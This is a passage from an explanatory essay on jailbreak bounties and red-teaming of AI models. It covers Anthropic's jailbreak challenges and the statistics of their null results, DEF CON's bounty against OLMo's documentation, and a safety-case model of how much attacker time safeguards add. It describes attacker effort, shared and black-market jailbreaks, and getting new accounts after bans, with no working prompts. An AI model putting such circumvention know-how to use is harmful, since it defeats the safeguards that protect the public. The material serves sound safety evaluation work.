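Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected company and publish statistics after a limited delay. CERT/CC, a coordination center at the Software Engineering Institute, has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process.

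Both writers stand to benefit from better treatment of outside testers, but the proposal is good. A trusted grader could confirm a break without showing the public how it worked, which is the closest thing to a witness that is possible in biology. The main drawback is that a clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many companies at once, so it would need excellent security.

Contests can also avoid the problem by testing rules that people can break harmlessly, as Gray Swan and UK AISI did in 2025. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan started a new version of its contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes.

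### The arithmetic of a null result

No one among the 183 active participants in Anthropic's 2024 round found a universal jailbreak. How low a success rate does that imply?

Suppose each participant had the same chance of success, *p*, and that one person's result did not affect another's. The chance that all 183 would fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁸³. If *p* were 1%, this would be about 16%, so the result is quite compatible with one person in a hundred being able to win. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a null result would happen only 5% of the time:

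(1 − *p*)¹⁸³ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/183 ≈ 1.6%

The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. Medical researchers use the same shortcut when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that the treatment never causes that side effect, and advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for it, how many patients took part and for how long.

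The true rate could be far lower than the 1.6% upper bound, but the 2024 result cannot rule out a rate that high, which would mean about 160 successes among 10,000 similar attackers. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, Anthropic would have needed roughly 30,000 participants, all of whom failed.

In the February 2025 demonstration, four of the 339 entrants passed every question. The table shows the rates for both rounds, counted in several ways.

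| What one counts | Successes | People | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, active participants | 0 | 183 | 0% | 1.6% |
| 2024, everyone invited | 0 | 405 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 2024, including the report that relied on a software bug | 1 | 183 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 2025, passed every question | 4 | 339 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 2025, clearly universal jailbreaks only | 1 | 339 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
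| 2025, everyone who tried | 4 | 13,960 | 0.03% | 0.07% |

The results of the two rounds are statistically hard to tell apart, even though Anthropic could present the first as a success and the second looked like a defeat. The second round's 1.2% success rate is below the first round's upper bound. Four successes assigned at random among the two rounds' 522 participants would all fall in the second round about 18% of the time.

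The rounds also measured different things. The 339 people counted in 2025 had all passed the first question, but people could count as active in 2024 without passing any. Including everyone who tried in 2025 lowers that year's success rate by a factor of about 40. The 2025 participants also had less time and fewer questions, faced a different system, got immediate feedback from the grader, and could pass without a universal jailbreak.

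The calculation also assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently, but people share jailbreaks. If one of 10,000 attackers found a universal jailbreak and posted it, the rest could copy it. The number of successes would then be close to zero or close to 10,000, and 160 would be unlikely. Even if each attacker had only a one-in-10,000 chance of finding such a jailbreak, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them did.

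Attackers also differ in skill. If one attacker in 20 is an expert with a 20% chance of winning and the others have no chance, the average chance is 1%. A contest that attracted nine of these experts would end without a winner about 13% of the time, but one with the same total number of participants and only two experts would do so 64% of the time.

The last problem is effort, because many of the 2024 participants may have stopped too soon. Together, the 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours each on average. Each of the 2025 winners needed at least 33 hours, though on a different system. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that participants were paid once an answer reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack.

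The difficulty remains if we count hours instead of people. By the same rule, zero successes in 4,720 hours implies a success rate below about one per 1,600 hours. But this treats 100 people who each try for an hour as equal to one person who tries for 100 hours, who is surely more dangerous.

### Paying for evidence of a pattern

The DEF CON organizers tried to build a bounty around claims about how a model usually behaves. They wrote deliberately lofty documentation for OLMo, an openly published model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and invited people to show that the claims were false. Over two days in August 2024, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

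A report had to show that the flaw was important, provide evidence for it and explain how it contradicted the documentation. The judges most often rejected reports for showing only one example of an already known kind of failure. McGregor and colleagues give the example of two cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing rulings that an AI model had invented. These could be instances of a known error rate or signs of a deeper problem that the developer ought to disclose, and two examples are not enough to tell which.

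Selective reporting makes single examples even less informative. Someone who tries 1,000 prompts and reports only the ten that worked has found a 1% failure rate, but a reader who sees only the report would see ten successes in ten attempts. The contest's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide their unsuccessful attempts.

Many participants found this way of working unfamiliar. To keep them interested, the judges offered $50 for a good single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. People could mass-produce single jailbreaks, so at the end of the first day the judges dropped the $50 reward and accepted jailbreaks only at the $500 level. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges at first rejected single prompts as evidence, and again when they dropped the $50 reward, but learned to collect systematic evidence and earned $2,350.

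Precommitment should prevent organizers from changing the rules partway through, although the change is forgivable in an experiment put together in three months. It would have helped to state a number in advance. If the organizers had claimed in the documentation that the filter blocked at least 95% of a certain kind of request, a participant could have worked out how many trials it would take to refute the claim, and the judges would have had less to decide.

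The exercise also showed that a developer can respond to a valid report by weakening the claim. A policy researcher demonstrated that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and that the documentation seemed to endorse this use. The organizers then made the documentation more accurate by saying that people should not use OLMo for legal advice, but they did not change the model.

### Turning hours of effort into an estimate of risk

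A company still has to decide what a bounty result means for a release. UK AISI's 2025 principles divide the work into five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. A bounty can supply evidence for the third step and, if it stays open, help with the fourth.

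The institute wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or check the developer's, and it sees value in publishing the final justification, redacted if necessary. These rules are sensible, but they set no numerical standard, and the developer still makes the final decision about its own product.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, goes further by calculating the risk. The attackers in the example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work on causing large-scale harm. The calculation starts with

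expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × *P*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one and *P* is the average chance of success. The developer works this out for a world with the guarded model and for a world without any model. The difference is the model's uplift.

In this calculation, safeguards add time. Suppose a novice needs *r* answers to reach a certain chance of success and can use *Q* answers a day. With an unguarded model, this takes *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for all those answers takes *E* days, the total is *r*/*Q* + *E* days, and fewer people will persist that long. The estimate of *E* comes from the testers' results.

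In a made-up example, ten people a year make an attempt. With an unguarded model, 40% of them would keep going for the ten weeks needed for a 10% chance of success, which gives 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 successes a year. If the safeguards add 20 weeks and only 5% would keep going for 30, the figure drops to 0.05. But if the testers were too slow and the safeguards add only ten weeks, and 15% would keep going for 20, the true figure is 0.15, three times the estimate.

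By this reasoning, the 33 hours or more that Anthropic's 2025 winners needed would be a modest obstacle in a project lasting months, since 33 hours is less than a week of full-time work. Novices would presumably take longer, and an attacker would lose more time if the company kept blocking jailbreaks and banning accounts.

The treatment of bans is one of the best ideas in the safety case. OpenAI's bounty disqualifies a prompt that triggers moderation. Clymer and colleagues would instead let testers continue, tell them when the company would have banned them, and add the time it takes to get a new account, as measured by a separate group of testers. An attack that gets several accounts banned then counts as a slow success, which is more realistic than counting it as a failure.

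Testing continues after release, possibly through a bounty, and the testers can buy jailbreaks on black markets as a real attacker might. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough.

Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes, for example, that attempts are independent. They admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but they think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Values that are too cautious, however, could raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

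Even so, the calculation lets critics challenge specific assumptions. They can argue that *E* is too high or that more people would persist, and then see how much the answer changes. The method is least useful for harms that need only a few answers or a few days, because a developer that takes a month to respond would act too late.
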